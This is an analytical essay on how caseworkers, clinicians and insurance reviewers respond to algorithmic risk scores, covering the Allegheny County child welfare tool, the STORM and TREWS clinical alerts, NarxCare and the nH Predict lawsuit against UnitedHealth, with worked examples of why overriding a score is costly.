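In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Wildeman (2026) analysed verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. The caseworkers paid attention to very high or very low scores and disregarded those in the middle. When they disagreed with a score, they said the algorithm gave too much weight to a family's history or to particular risk factors and lacked information about the context. They seldom changed a decision to match the score, but Wildeman found no principled resistance to the tool. The caseworkers seem to have thought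 it usually added little.

### What workers did when the score was wrong

The software fault in Allegheny County comes closest to a field experiment on erroneous scores. When a worker ran the tool, some database queries wrongly returned zeros, so a parent with several earlier referrals might count as having none. Researchers later recalculated the scores from corrected inputs and compared them with the scores workers had seen. Most of the scores workers saw were right or nearly right, and the wrong ones were usually too low.

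Workers treated families with the same displayed score differently, so they were not simply following the screen. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that, among referrals showing a score between 11 and 15, workers investigated almost 60 per cent of those whose recalculated score was higher and about 30 per cent of the rest.

Investigators' findings give some reason to think these were good decisions. In the same range, investigators opened a case for more than half of the investigated families whose scores were too low, compared with 15 per cent of the others. They hadn't seen either score, though they could see much of the same history.

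Workers did less to correct scores that were too high than scores that were too low, so they protected families whose risk the tool had overstated less well than children whose risk it had understated. Cheng and Chouldechova found that the chance of investigation was 12 percentage points higher when a score was too low than when the same score was correct. When a score was too high, the chance was only about 4 points lower, and outside the mandatory group the difference was not significant.

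Cheng and Chouldechova offer two explanations, which may both be true. Staff may worry more about missing a child at risk than about investigating needlessly, and overstated scores may be harder to recognise. The second is plausible given how the fault worked. A worker who sees a low score and then opens a file full of earlier referrals has an obvious reason to doubt the score. A high score beside a thin file is harder to dismiss, because she may assume that it reflects something she missed.

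Among referrals that belonged in the mandatory group, workers investigated about the same share whatever the screen showed, even when the displayed score was more than 12 points too low. This seems to imply that the label made no difference, yet the share investigated had jumped when the tool arrived. The faulty cases are probably a poor comparison group. A score can fall by 12 points only if the fault has left a great deal of a family's history out of the score, and the records of such families would alarm a worker who read them.

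The study can't show how well workers would catch other errors, because the correct records were one click away and many workers had learnt to read them before the county had a score. If the records themselves had been wrong, the workers would have had only the call to rely on. Some of the discrepancies were also not true errors, but arose because the county later changed its record of who had harmed the child, which nobody could have known at the time.

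De-Arteaga and colleagues also suggest that the tool's lack of explanations may have helped. A list of the inputs on the screen might have exposed the fault, but it might also have persuaded workers that they didn't need to open the file.

The fault lasted until February 2019, two and a half years after the launch. Cheng and Chouldechova report that the workers didn't know the system was faulty, even though the workers corrected many individual scores. A worker who often disagrees with the scores may just conclude that they are not very good. These disagreements can lead to a repair only if someone collects them and looks for a pattern.

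### Experience

Any worker could read the correct records, so it mattered whether workers knew how to use them. Cheng and Chouldechova divided the hotline's 76 workers by experience. Eleven senior workers had each handled at least 300 referrals before the tool's launch and at least 300 after it, and 16 junior workers had started after the launch. The other 49 were temporary staff, who took about a quarter of the referrals.

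Junior workers followed the score more closely than senior workers. Each extra point on the score was associated with a rise of about 1.1 percentage points in a junior worker's chance of screening a referral in, compared with 0.8 for a senior worker. From a score of 1 to a score of 20, the rise was about 21 percentage points for juniors and 15 for seniors. Juniors were also less likely to screen referrals in overall. With the other characteristics of a referral held equal, the gap was about 10 percentage points at a score of 1, but only about 4 at a score of 20.

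This agrees with the laboratory result that suggestions sway inexperienced radiologists more than experienced ones, but the difference here is small. Temporary staff, who also had less practice than the seniors, gave the score about the same weight as the seniors. The study found no evidence that experience affected how well workers compensated for the fault. Supervisors also said they sometimes gave the more complex cases to experienced staff, which could explain part of the gap in investigations.

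We can't tell from the figures which group decided better. A new worker may be right to rely on a score while she learns. But child protection agencies lose staff quickly, and once the last senior workers leave, nobody at the hotline will have done the job without a score. Most of the evidence that workers can correct the score comes from a period when many of them had worked without one.

### Did decisions improve?

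The county commissioned two evaluations from Stanford University. In the first, *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool*, Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2019) followed referrals for 17 months. They examined, among other outcomes, whether more of the investigated children turned out to need further action and whether fewer of those screened out were reported to the hotline again within two months. Rittenhouse and colleagues write that decisions to investigate appeared to become more accurate, particularly for White children, but that the evaluation had limited statistical power.

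The second evaluation, *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County* (Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, 2023), compared about 31,000 children from before the tool with about 20,000 from after October 2019, when a revised version was in use. The chance of an investigation rose by 2 percentage points. All of that rise came from the high-risk protocol, since the chance fell in every other risk group.

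Among children whom the county screened out, the share who came back within 180 days with a referral serious enough for the agency to open a case fell by 2.7 percentage points, or 41 per cent. This is the most encouraging result, because one would expect the share to rise if workers had been wrongly dismissing more children.

Other results are harder to attribute to the tool. Among investigated children, removals from home within 180 days fell by a third, but they fell by the same proportion after allegations of abuse, where the score is not used. The share of investigations that led the agency to open a case fell by 20 per cent, and by 18 per cent after abuse allegations. De-Arteaga and colleagues, however, found that this share rose from 18 to 21 per cent in the tool's first 17 months. Allegheny County DHS calls the evidence on this point inconclusive.

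The abuse allegations are a useful check on what happens after an investigation, but not on the result for screened-out children, because the county never screens out an abuse allegation. The pandemic also began midway through the later period, and the county changed other policies along with the tool. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince conclude that the tool and those changes together brought modest improvements, and they don't claim to separate their effects. That seems about right, since the evaluation gives some evidence that the arrangement as a whole was safe and much weaker evidence about what the score contributed.

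### Two comparisons of racial disparity

Before the tool, the county was 11 percentage points more likely to investigate a discretionary referral if it involved a Black child than if it involved only White children. Two studies measured the tool's effect on this gap against different baselines, so their findings appear to contradict each other. Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues (2022) found that workers' decisions produced a smaller racial disparity than the score alone would have. Rittenhouse and colleagues found that introducing the score reduced the disparity in workers' decisions.

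Both findings can be true, because the studies use different comparisons. Suppose, using partly invented numbers, that the gap is 11 points when workers decide alone, 8 when they decide with the score, and 15 if the county follows the score in every case. Workers then reduce the score's gap by 7 points and the score reduces the workers' gap by 3, so the combination produces a smaller gap than either alone.

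Rittenhouse and colleagues estimate from 79,725 discretionary referrals between 2010 and 2019 that the tool reduced the gap between Black and White families by 3.3 percentage points. Among referrals scoring 18 to 20, the gap fell by 6 points, from about 9 to about 3. A default can have this effect by treating all families above the threshold alike. Workers had been more likely to screen out high-scoring White families than high-scoring Black ones, so a default of investigating both added proportionately more White families.

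The timing also suggests that the default caused most of the reduction in the racial gap. Across all referrals, the gap fell sharply in the tool's first year and then partly returned, but in the high-risk range the reduction lasted. Rittenhouse and colleagues therefore warn that a tool that only gives workers information, without a default, may have different effects. However, a randomised trial in Colorado found a smaller racial gap with a score that carried no default, though few of the families there were Black.

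A smaller gap would not be an improvement if the county had reached it by ignoring Black children in danger or investigating White families at random. To check, Rittenhouse and colleagues counted referrals that the county screened out but in which a child entered foster care within six months. These fell from 30 to 27 per 1,000 referrals involving Black children, and from 15 to 12 per 1,000 involving White children. Investigations that led to no placement also fell slightly for both groups overall, but they rose among the highest-scoring families. So the default probably helped workers catch some serious cases they would have missed, but also led them to investigate some other families without removing a child. Whether that was worth it depends on how much harm an investigation does, which the study doesn't measure.

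Two of the three researchers, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, built the tool under contract to the county. They still work with the county and have interests in a data analytics company. They disclose these ties, and other researchers can ask the county for the data, but the ties are a reason to want an independent replication. The county's 2024 review cites an earlier version of the study in which the gap among the highest-risk referrals fell by 83 per cent, but the published figure is 65 per cent.

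Rittenhouse and colleagues object that the comparison by Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues is purely theoretical, because the developers never meant the tool to work without human supervision. The objection is fair if someone uses the comparison to argue that the tool made Allegheny County's decisions more unequal. It is weaker if the question is what workers contribute. An agency considering removing the override needs to know what the score would do alone, and it can't learn that by comparing workers with and without the tool.

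The software fault makes these gaps harder to interpret. Cheng and Chouldechova found that it was more likely to overstate White children's scores and, at a given displayed score, more often understated Black children's scores. Among referrals with the same displayed score, workers were 3.5 percentage points more likely to screen in those involving Black children, which looks like bias. After the researchers accounted for the fault, the difference was 0.2 points and no longer significant. Much of the apparent bias came from workers correcting scores that were too low. An auditor who had only the displayed scores and the final decisions would probably have blamed the workers for the difference.

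### How workers get round a score

Interviews reveal pressures that the override rate does not show. According to Allegheny County DHS, Kawakami and colleagues (2022) observed and interviewed the county's hotline workers. The workers used the details of each allegation to work out what was happening in the family, and judged the score against that account. But some felt pressure to follow the tool, or were reluctant to do the extra work that disagreeing required. They also felt that the agency discounted their feedback.

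The department concludes from this and other research that workers use the tool prudently. The override rate partly supports this, since workers who override a third of recommendations aren't following the tool blindly. But it doesn't show how many more they would have overridden if disagreeing had taken no more effort than agreeing.

The workers also knew little about how the tool calculated its scores, despite their training. Some tried to understand a score by running the tool again with slightly different data. A worker could use the same method to find out which entry keeps a family out of the high-risk protocol.

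Workers have done much the same with older tools. Many agencies use structured forms on which the worker answers set questions and adds up the points. Research by Gillingham and Humphreys and by Bosk describes workers who filled in the form after they had decided, or adjusted their answers to get the result they wanted. The file then shows complete agreement between worker and score, although the score had no influence on the decision. An agreement rate can't distinguish this from automation deference, where the worker follows the score.

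Adjusting answers in this way can protect a family from a crude form, but it also hides the worker's disagreement from supervisors, who could question an open override, and from researchers, who could count it. The false entry may then feed into the family's next assessment.

The Allegheny tool leaves less room for this because most of its inputs come from databases that the hotline worker doesn't control. But she helps decide whom to list on the referral, and the model uses the records of everyone listed. If she is unsure whether the mother's former boyfriend still lives in the home, whether she lists him may determine if the family gets a numeric score or the high-risk protocol.

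## What happens when clinicians must respond to a risk score?

Hospital staff dismiss most of the automated warnings they see, so the first difficulty with a risk score is often getting clinicians to look at it. Some health systems have tried to solve this by requiring or recording a response.

### Why clinicians dismiss most alerts

When a doctor orders a drug electronically, software checks it against the patient's other drugs and allergies and may interrupt the order with an alert. The doctor can override the alert with a click, sometimes after picking a reason from a list. Most of these alerts come from fixed rules, not risk scores, but they work like recommendations. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* found that doctors in one hospital overrode 92 per cent of 7,098 drug interaction alerts. The earlier studies it cites found override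 rates between 58 and 96 per cent.

The usual explanation is alert fatigue, in which people who get too many alerts stop weighing each one. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* describes this as a shift from analysis to quick, habitual judgment. False alarms speed up the shift, because a doctor who has rightly dismissed thirty alerts is likely to dismiss the next one unread. *Pharmacists' Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review* cites research in which acceptance fell by about 30 per cent with each additional alert during a patient's visit. At that rate, a doctor who accepts half of all first alerts would accept about 12 per cent of fifth alerts.

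A high override rate does not prove fatigue, though. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* describes a medical centre whose staff received an average of 48 alerts per admission, 92 per cent of which were judged clinically insignificant on later review. If 8 of every 100 alerts matter, a doctor who overrides 92 may have accepted exactly the right eight. If she picked eight at random, she probably accepted at most one of the important alerts. The override rate is the same in both cases, so, like the hotline's agreement rate, it does not show how well she chose. The medical centre withdrew its system and redesigned it with 75 per cent fewer alerts, which staff accepted more readily.

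Clinicians also override some alerts while planning to follow up. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* examined an alert about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. Clinicians overrode it 742 times out of 1,243, and in 650 of those overrides they gave as their reason that they would repeat the measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient. Those plans are sensible, but selecting one doesn't show that the clinician carried it out.

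### STORM and the mandatory case review

The US Veterans Health Administration (VHA) required clinicians to respond to the risk score from its Stratification Tool for Opioid Risk Mitigation (STORM). STORM estimates the chance that a patient with an opioid prescription will have an overdose or a suicide-related event within a year. A dashboard shows clinicians the estimate, the factors behind it and a list of protective measures, such as a naloxone kit. Naloxone is a drug that reverses overdoses.

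In March 2018 the VHA ordered its medical centres to review every patient whom STORM labelled "very high" risk, at first the top 1 per cent. A team from several disciplines had to examine the patient's risk, prescriptions and protective measures, and record the review. The team did not have to agree with the estimate or change a prescription. On paper, then, the score made a review mandatory but only informed treatment decisions.

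A randomised trial tested what happened when the VHA extended the duty to the top 5 per cent. All 140 medical centres made the change, but they were randomly assigned to do so in either February or August 2019. In this stepped-wedge design, each centre supplies first untreated and then treated patients. The trial followed 44,042 patients for up to 127 days. Their estimated risk lay between the old and new thresholds, roughly 6 to 17 per cent. STORM covered all of these patients, so the trial compared a score that carried a label and a duty with a score alone.

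| | Before the duty applied | After it applied |
|---|---|---|
| Had a case review | 4.2% | 29.8% |
| Had a recorded serious adverse event | 12.2% | 12.2% |
| Died | 6.7% | 6.9% |

The raw death rates show no benefit. After the researchers adjusted for the month, the medical centre and the patients' characteristics, the odds of death were 22 per cent lower under the duty, with a margin of error from 6 to 35 per cent. Adjusting for time is necessary because treated patients come from later months, and death rates may have changed for other reasons. But it makes the result depend more on a statistical model than it would in a trial that randomised patients individually. The researchers also added death as an exploratory outcome after the trial had begun.

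The researchers had reason to add mortality as an outcome, because deaths are recorded however often a patient sees a clinician. VHA records include a fall or an overdose only if a VHA clinician documents it. Patients under review may see clinicians more often, so more of their accidents may be recorded, which could hide a real drop in adverse events.

It is unclear how the duty saved lives, if it did. Applied to a death rate of 6.7 per cent, the estimate implies about 1.4 fewer deaths per 100 patients. The duty led to roughly 26 additional reviews per 100 patients. If the people reviewed were at average risk, one would expect about 1.7 deaths among them. To produce the whole benefit, the reviews would have had to prevent about four-fifths of those deaths, which hardly any treatment does. Perhaps teams chose to review the patients in most danger, or the "very high" label changed the care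 of patients whom nobody formally reviewed. The true effect may also be smaller than the estimate. The low end of the margin of error is about 0.4 fewer deaths per 100, which the reviews could more plausibly explain. Patients under the duty did receive slightly more protective measures, about half a measure more each on average.

Li, Barr and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of Mandated Case Review Policy on Opioid Discontinuation and Mortality*, studied 10,685 patients from the trial who had taken opioids for a long time. When case review was mandatory, patients were 11 percentage points less likely to be taken off opioids and 3.3 points less likely to die. Critics of opioid risk scores fear the opposite effect, that a high score leads doctors to stop a prescription abruptly, which can cause withdrawal and drive people to illegal drugs. A team that has to work out a treatment plan may instead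 decide that stopping the drug is more dangerous than continuing it.

The duty may have harmed another group. Auty, Barr and colleagues (2023), in *Effect of a Veterans Health Administration mandate to case review patients*, studied 28,251 patients whom VHA doctors diagnosed with opioid use disorder during the trial. The odds of death within 90 days were 1.74 times as high at centres where the wider duty applied. Among patients who had an opioid prescription before the diagnosis and none after it, the odds were 5.87 times as high, but there were so few deaths that the true figure could be anywhere from about 2 to 19. Rastegar, a physician commenting on the study, suggests that doctors may have stopped opioids too quickly, or that centres had too little support to offer these patients.

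Together the two analyses suggest that reviews help when they keep a patient in treatment and harm when they end treatment. This is plausible but far from established. The duty was in effect at some centres when doctors made the diagnoses, and reviews may have led doctors there to diagnose sicker people, in which case the extra deaths would partly reflect who got the diagnosis. Also, a patient who dies within days of a diagnosis can't collect another prescription, so the group with the most alarming figure would contain unusually many early deaths whatever effect the reviews had.

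### A duty that most patients never felt

Even with the duty in force, about 70 per cent of the trial's patients had no recorded review during follow-up. Extending the label from the top 1 to the top 5 per cent made about five times as many patients eligible, and many centres lacked the staff to review them. A mandatory response therefore had the same weakness as a right to override, because the VHA could write it into the rules but clinicians still needed time to act on it.

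The VHA also tested whether threatening centres with extra oversight would help. According to *Protocol for evaluating the nationwide implementation of the VA Stratification Tool*, a randomly chosen half of the centres received a version of the 2018 order under which they would get extra oversight, along with support, if they completed too few reviews. An abstract in *Proceedings from the 12th Annual Conference on the Science of Dissemination* puts the required completion rate at 97 per cent. In *Randomized Policy Evaluation of the Veterans Health Administration Stratification Tool*, Minegishi, Garrido and colleagues (2022) found no link between the threat and adverse events or deaths. Patients at centres without the threat were more likely to get a review.

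Nobody has explained that last result, though it fits the earlier finding that making professional pilots accountable did not significantly affect their performance. Minegishi and colleagues still conclude that the policy as a whole probably focused clinicians' attention on very high-risk patients. Their comparison can't show this, because both groups of centres had the policy and differed only in the threat.

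### TREWS and the prompt answer

Sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its organs, can kill within days, so doctors try to give antibiotics within hours. Five hospitals in the Johns Hopkins network used the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), which estimates from a patient's record whether he is developing sepsis. A clinician who gets an alert opens a page in the record and enters her evaluation, including whether she thinks the patient has sepsis.

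Clinicians responded to TREWS alerts far more often than they usually respond to drug alerts. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* reports that clinicians evaluated 89 per cent of 31,591 alerts, and 73 per cent within three hours. They confirmed sepsis in 38 per cent of the alerts they evaluated, so out of every 100 alerts they confirmed about 34, evaluated another 55 without confirming them and left 11 unanswered. A manager who counted every unconfirmed alert as an override would report an override rate of 66 per cent and might blame alert fatigue, although clinicians had left only 11 per cent unanswered.

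Clinicians probably found TREWS alerts easier to take seriously because there were fewer of them and a larger share were correct. TREWS raised about seven alerts for every 100 hospital encounters and, at the clinicians' request, waited for a sign of organ dysfunction before alerting. At other hospitals, fewer than 20 per cent of patients flagged by the older kind of alert had sepsis.

Adams and colleagues (2022) then asked whether a prompt response was associated with better outcomes. They studied 6,877 patients with sepsis whose alert came before any antibiotics. After adjustment for how ill the patients were and how their illness presented, the rate of death in hospital was 3.3 percentage points lower, or about 19 per cent lower in relative terms, among those whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours than among the rest.

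Patients were grouped by how fast clinicians responded, not at random, and the things that make a clinician respond fast may also keep patients alive. Suppose that confirming an alert has no effect on survival. Of 200 patients with sepsis, 100 have obvious symptoms and a 10 per cent chance of dying, and 100 have confusing symptoms and a 20 per cent chance. Clinicians promptly confirm 80 of the obvious cases and 40 of the confusing ones. Of the 120 patients with a prompt confirmation, 16 die, or 13 per cent. Of the other 80, 14 die, or 17.5 per cent. Prompt confirmation appears to save about four lives in 100, but the difference arises only because a larger share of the promptly confirmed patients had obvious symptoms.

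Adams and colleagues could adjust for symptoms that the record captures, but not fully for a ward that was short of nurses that night or a doctor who is quick with everything, including alerts. The bias could also run the other way if clinicians respond fastest to the patients who look closest to death. Every patient in the comparison had an alert, so it can't show whether patients do better with TREWS than without it. Scientific American therefore went further than the design allows when it reported that the results suggest TREWS reduced mortality.

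*Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* pooled 18 studies and found that the risk of death was 19 per cent lower with an alert system. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, a review, describes a cluster-randomised trial at one hospital in Thailand. In that trial, 68 per cent of sepsis patients received antibiotics within an hour of arrival with a machine-learning alert, compared with about 60 per cent without. This is good evidence that an alert can speed up treatment. Only three of the 11 studies of machine-learning alerts in that review looked at what happened to patients or their care.

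### Reviewing the patient or approving the score

Both programmes required clinicians to respond to a score, but in different ways. Under a duty to review, a clinician must find out what the patient needs, whereas a duty to approve requires her to state whether she accepts the score.

Frank, an invented veteran, has used opioids for years after a back injury, and his estimated risk of an overdose or suicide-related event in the coming year is 8 per cent. A doctor asked to approve that figure has almost no basis for judging it. Even if it is exactly right, 92 of every 100 patients like Frank will have no such event, so what happens to him would not show whether she was right to sign. A doctor asked instead to review Frank's case might discover that he lives alone, has started drinking and owns no naloxone. She can act on these facts whether his true risk is 5 per cent or 12.

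STORM's results support the duty to review, subject to the reservations already given about the size of the effect and possible harm to some patients. The trial had no group in which clinicians had to approve or reject the estimate, so an agency can't cite it as evidence that signing off on scores provides oversight.

Adams and colleagues found that patients did better when a clinician promptly agreed with a TREWS alert, but they studied only patients who really had sepsis, for whom agreeing was correct. Clinicians did not confirm sepsis in most of the alerts they evaluated. If the hospitals had pressed them to confirm, some patients would have received strong antibiotics for an illness they didn't have, and the comparison leaves those patients out. At most, the results favour a quick evaluation by a clinician who is free to disagree, rather than approval itself.

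Prompting clinicians to act may also change care without visibly affecting survival. I.M. Matters' *Clinical decision tool increased OUD treatment orders in primary care* (2025) summarises a trial with 10,891 patients who had opioid use disorder, a recent overdose or a high risk score. When clinicians had the tool, 14.0 per cent of patients got an order for medication or a referral to treatment within 30 days, compared with 9.4 per cent without it. Mortality did not differ. However, fewer than five extra patients in 100 got an order or referral, so even an effective treatment would have changed the overall death rate very little. *Machine Learning Prediction and Reducing Overdoses With Electronic Health Record Nudges (mPROVEN)* (Gellad, Chen and colleagues, 2026) sets out the plan for a further trial, which combines a machine-learning prediction of overdose with prompts to primary care clinicians.

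### Prescription-drug scores and refusals of care

Nearly every US state keeps a database of prescriptions for opioids and other controlled drugs. NarxCare, a commercial product of Bamboo Health, turns these records into scores that doctors and pharmacists see on their screens. KFF Health News' *Artificial Intelligence May Influence Whether You Can Get Pain Medication* reports that Elizabeth Amirault went to an Indiana hospital in severe pain in August 2022. She recalls a nurse practitioner telling her, "Your Narx Score is so high, I can't give you any narcotics."

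If he said that, he treated an advisory score as binding. Bamboo Health states that NarxCare assists providers and does not make prescribing decisions. In its opioid guideline, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC, 2022) likewise tells clinicians to read prescription data in the context of other clinical information.

The evidence that these scores cause refusals is weak because it comes mainly from patients and their advocates, who can report what a clinician said but not what he would have done without the score. He would still have seen the patient's list of prescriptions, which can itself look suspicious if it shows several surgeons and pharmacies. He may also have feared for his licence. KFF Health News reports that law enforcement raided a Michigan pain specialist's office over his prescribing, and that he lost his licence before a jury acquitted him. The patients' accounts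 may be true, but they don't show how often the score causes a refusal.

Researchers know somewhat more about whether the scores are accurate. According to *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Prescribing in Opioid Use Disorder Care*, a commonly cited study found only fair agreement between a NarxCare-type score and a standard questionnaire about substance use. In *Algorithmic opacity in opioid risk scoring*, Wang, Stofer and colleagues (2026) tried to rebuild the NarxCare overdose model from the company's published description. The company reported a precision of 0.75, meaning three-quarters of flagged patients had the outcome. The rebuilt models' precision ranged from 0.01 to 0.32, but they predicted different outcomes, such as starting treatment for opioid use disorder, while the company had trained its model on overdose deaths. Wang and colleagues therefore claim only that outsiders can't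 check NarxCare's scores, not that the scores are wrong.

A fairly simple experiment could show whether the scores cause refusals. A health system would randomly assign clinicians to see the prescription record with or without the score, then compare how many of each group's patients lost their medication and how many came to harm.

Clinicians might plausibly ignore a drug alert but obey a Narx Score, though this has not been tested. An interaction alert interrupts an order the doctor has already decided on, so obeying it makes more work for her. A high Narx Score supports refusing opioids, which takes less time than writing a treatment plan and protects her if the patient later overdoses, but leaves the patient in pain. STORM's patients also had high scores, yet the long-term opioid users among them stayed on opioids more often when clinicians had a duty to review their cases. Those clinicians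 had to record a review of the whole case, while a clinician who refuses opioids because of a Narx Score only has to mention the number.

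## How does an advisory score become binding in practice?

An agency can make a score nearly binding, even if its rules call the score advisory, by organising work so that practitioners find it harder to disagree with the score than to agree. Managers sometimes do this deliberately, but it can also happen by accident, because each measure that contributes to it has a sensible purpose.

### What makes an override expensive

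First, rejecting a score takes more time than following it. A practitioner can follow a score without reading the file, but she has to read the file to reject the score responsibly, so she follows the score in cases she has no time to study.

Many agencies also require written reasons for overriding a score but not for agreeing with it. The reasons help supervisors understand the decision and can help developers improve the tool. But if each explanation takes half an hour, a worker who overrides ten scores a week spends five hours on writing that a colleague who follows the scores avoids. Her explanations also stay on file, where someone may criticise them later.

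Targets tied to the score have a stronger effect. A manager might want fewer than one decision in ten to depart from the score, or average spending to stay near the forecast. Each override then uses part of a limited allowance. A worker who has used up her allowance by the twentieth of the month has a reason to follow the next score even if it is plainly wrong.

Auditors add to the pressure when they choose whose work to check. They have limited time, so they tend to look at the people who stand out by overriding most often. Someone who accepts every score attracts no attention, although she has passed on all of the tool's mistakes. The easiest way to avoid an audit is to override less, whether or not the overrides were good.

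Blame also gives practitioners a reason to follow the score. The EDPS describes their fear of overriding a score that later proves right. They have less to fear from following a wrong score, because they can share the blame with the managers who bought the tool and the company that built it.

### A nurse who thinks the score is probably wrong

Nora, an invented nurse, reviews nursing home stays for an insurer. The insurer's software predicts that Walter, who has broken his hip, will need 17 days. Nora has read his notes and thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that he needs longer. She can follow the prediction and let his cover end, or override it and extend his stay.

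Her personal costs can all be counted in hours, if a reprimand counts as the number of extra hours she would work to avoid it. Suppose that:

- an override takes 45 minutes of writing, and agreement takes none
- if she overrides and the prediction was right, there is a 25 per cent chance that an auditor notices, and the reprimand is as bad as 20 hours of work
- if she follows the prediction and it was wrong, there is a 5 per cent chance that anyone traces the mistake to her, and the trouble is as bad as 10 hours of work

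If she overrides the prediction, she can expect to lose 0.75 hours to writing and 0.4 × 0.25 × 20 = 2 hours to blame, a total of 2 hours and 45 minutes. If she follows it, she can expect to lose 0.6 × 0.05 × 10 = 0.3 hours, or 18 minutes. She therefore does better by following the prediction, even though she believes it is probably wrong.

Even if she were certain that the prediction was wrong, overriding it would take her longer than following it. If *p* is the probability that the prediction is wrong, overriding takes 0.75 + 5(1 − *p*) hours on average and following takes 0.5*p*. When *p* is 1, overriding takes 45 minutes and following takes 30.

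The insurer could change this without touching the software or the rules on who decides:

| What the insurer changes | How sure Nora must be before an override pays |
|---|---|
| Nothing | It never pays |
| Requires the same written reasons for agreeing | 91% |
| Audits and blames both mistakes equally | 58% |
| Makes both changes | 50% |

With these numbers, equalizing the blame for following and overriding the score would affect Nora's decision much more than equalizing the paperwork. If an insurer made overrides quicker to record but still audited only the people who override, her decision would hardly change.

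Nora also cares about Walter. Overriding the score takes her about two and a half hours more than following it, and has a 60 per cent chance of sparing him an early discharge. She will therefore override if sparing him is worth more to her than about four hours of her own time. Many nurses would do that for one patient. But if a case like Walter's comes up every working day, overriding each time would take her about twelve hours a week, and she will probably start to override only for the patients she worries about most.

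### nH Predict and the nursing home stay

A lawsuit against UnitedHealth Group, the largest health insurer in the United States, depends on whether an advisory estimate became binding on reviewers in practice. The company sells Medicare Advantage plans, under which a private insurer provides the benefits of Medicare, the federal programme for older and disabled people. Its subsidiary naviHealth manages patients' care after they leave hospital, and uses a tool called nH Predict to estimate, among other things, how long a patient will stay in a skilled nursing facility. The tool compares each patient with a database of about six million others, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers.

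The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man who fractured his leg and ankle in 2022. According to the newsletter, UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died.

UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) sets out the company's position that naviHealth does not use nH Predict to deny care. Its care coordinators, licensed professionals such as nurses and physical therapists, may approve a stay but not deny one. They use the prediction to plan the patient's discharge and to help choose the next review date, though the company says they set that date by their own clinical judgment. If a coordinator can't establish that a stay is still medically necessary, she refers it to a medical director, a physician who applies Medicare's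 criteria to the individual patient and, the company says, does not rely on nH Predict.

KFF Health News' *Care Denials By UnitedHealth Were Driven By Algorithms, Staff Allege*, however, summarises a November 2023 report by the health news outlet STAT that the company had pressed medical staff to end payments "in lockstep with a computer algorithm's calculations". The Online Journalism Awards' entry on STAT's series, *Denied by AI*, states that naviHealth set an overall target of keeping stays within 1 per cent of the projected days, and that employees who did not stick closely to the projections could lose their jobs. HEALTH CARE un-covered traces the target to internal documents for 2023.

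A 1 per cent target leaves little room. If a coordinator has 100 patients with a predicted stay of 17 days each, the predictions add up to 1,700 days, and she can exceed that total by 17 days. One patient who needs twice the predicted stay uses up the whole allowance, unless others go home early.

The company's statement and STAT's report could both be literally true. Suppose a coordinator under pressure to meet the target schedules Walter's review for day 16 and refers him to a medical director. The director, who has never seen the prediction, ends Walter's cover on day 17. No physician would have used the tool to deny care, but the prediction would have helped determine when Walter's stay was reviewed, and the target would have given the coordinator a reason to refer him instead of approving more days. The company employs about 1,500 coordinators for continued stays and about 122 medical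 directors for all its reviews, so the coordinators' choices determine which cases the physicians see.

*Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses and Production of Documents* (2026) goes further, alleging that the tool's "recommendations" dictate coverage decisions and that the company disciplines or dismisses employees who deviate from them. UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed in September, denies both allegations.

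The plaintiffs also cite an October 2024 report by the majority staff of a US Senate subcommittee, which they say shows that the company's denial rate for care after a hospital stay rose from 8.7 per cent in 2019 to 22.7 per cent in 2022. The tool's effect can't be isolated from these figures. NaviHealth took over the reviews for these plans in July 2019, the same month it began using nH Predict for them, so the reviewers changed along with the software. Such care also includes stays in rehabilitation hospitals and long-term acute care hospitals, where the company says it doesn't use the tool.

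The best-known figure in the case, a "90 per cent error rate", is even weaker evidence. It comes from the complaint, which alleges that about 90 per cent of appealed denials were overturned but that only about 0.2 per cent of patients appealed. Out of 10,000 denials, that would mean about 20 appeals and 18 reversals, with no information about the other 9,980. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the true error rate could be far below 90 per cent.

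Figures for Medicare Advantage insurers as a whole are more informative, because more people appealed. HEALTH CARE un-covered reports that patients appealed about 12 per cent of insurers' 2023 denials, and that more than 80 per cent of those appeals succeeded. Insurers therefore reversed about 10 of every 100 denials. If a reversal means that the denial was wrong, at least that many were wrong, and we don't know how many of the 88 unappealed denials were also wrong.

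### What the court has decided

In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but he let the plaintiffs continue with claims for breach of contract and of the duty of good faith. The company had promised in its plan documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make coverage decisions, so the remaining question is whether it kept that promise when it used nH Predict. In June 2025 he confirmed that the contract claims cover only breaches of the plan documents, so the court doesn't have to decide whether Lokken needed more care.

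The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (March 2026) requires UnitedHealth Group to produce performance and disciplinary documents, going back to November 2017, for all coordinators who make recommendations about post-hospital care and for the medical directors. The court rejected the company's argument that the coordinators' performance targets were irrelevant because coordinators can't deny care. The company must also produce documents on the tool's purpose, on any savings it expected in post-hospital care when it acquired naviHealth, and on oversight by its internal AI Review Board.

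The court refused to order disclosure of the data, rules, source code and medical guidelines that nH Predict is based on. The plaintiffs may therefore learn a lot about how managers treated staff who departed from the predictions, but much less about how accurate the predictions were.

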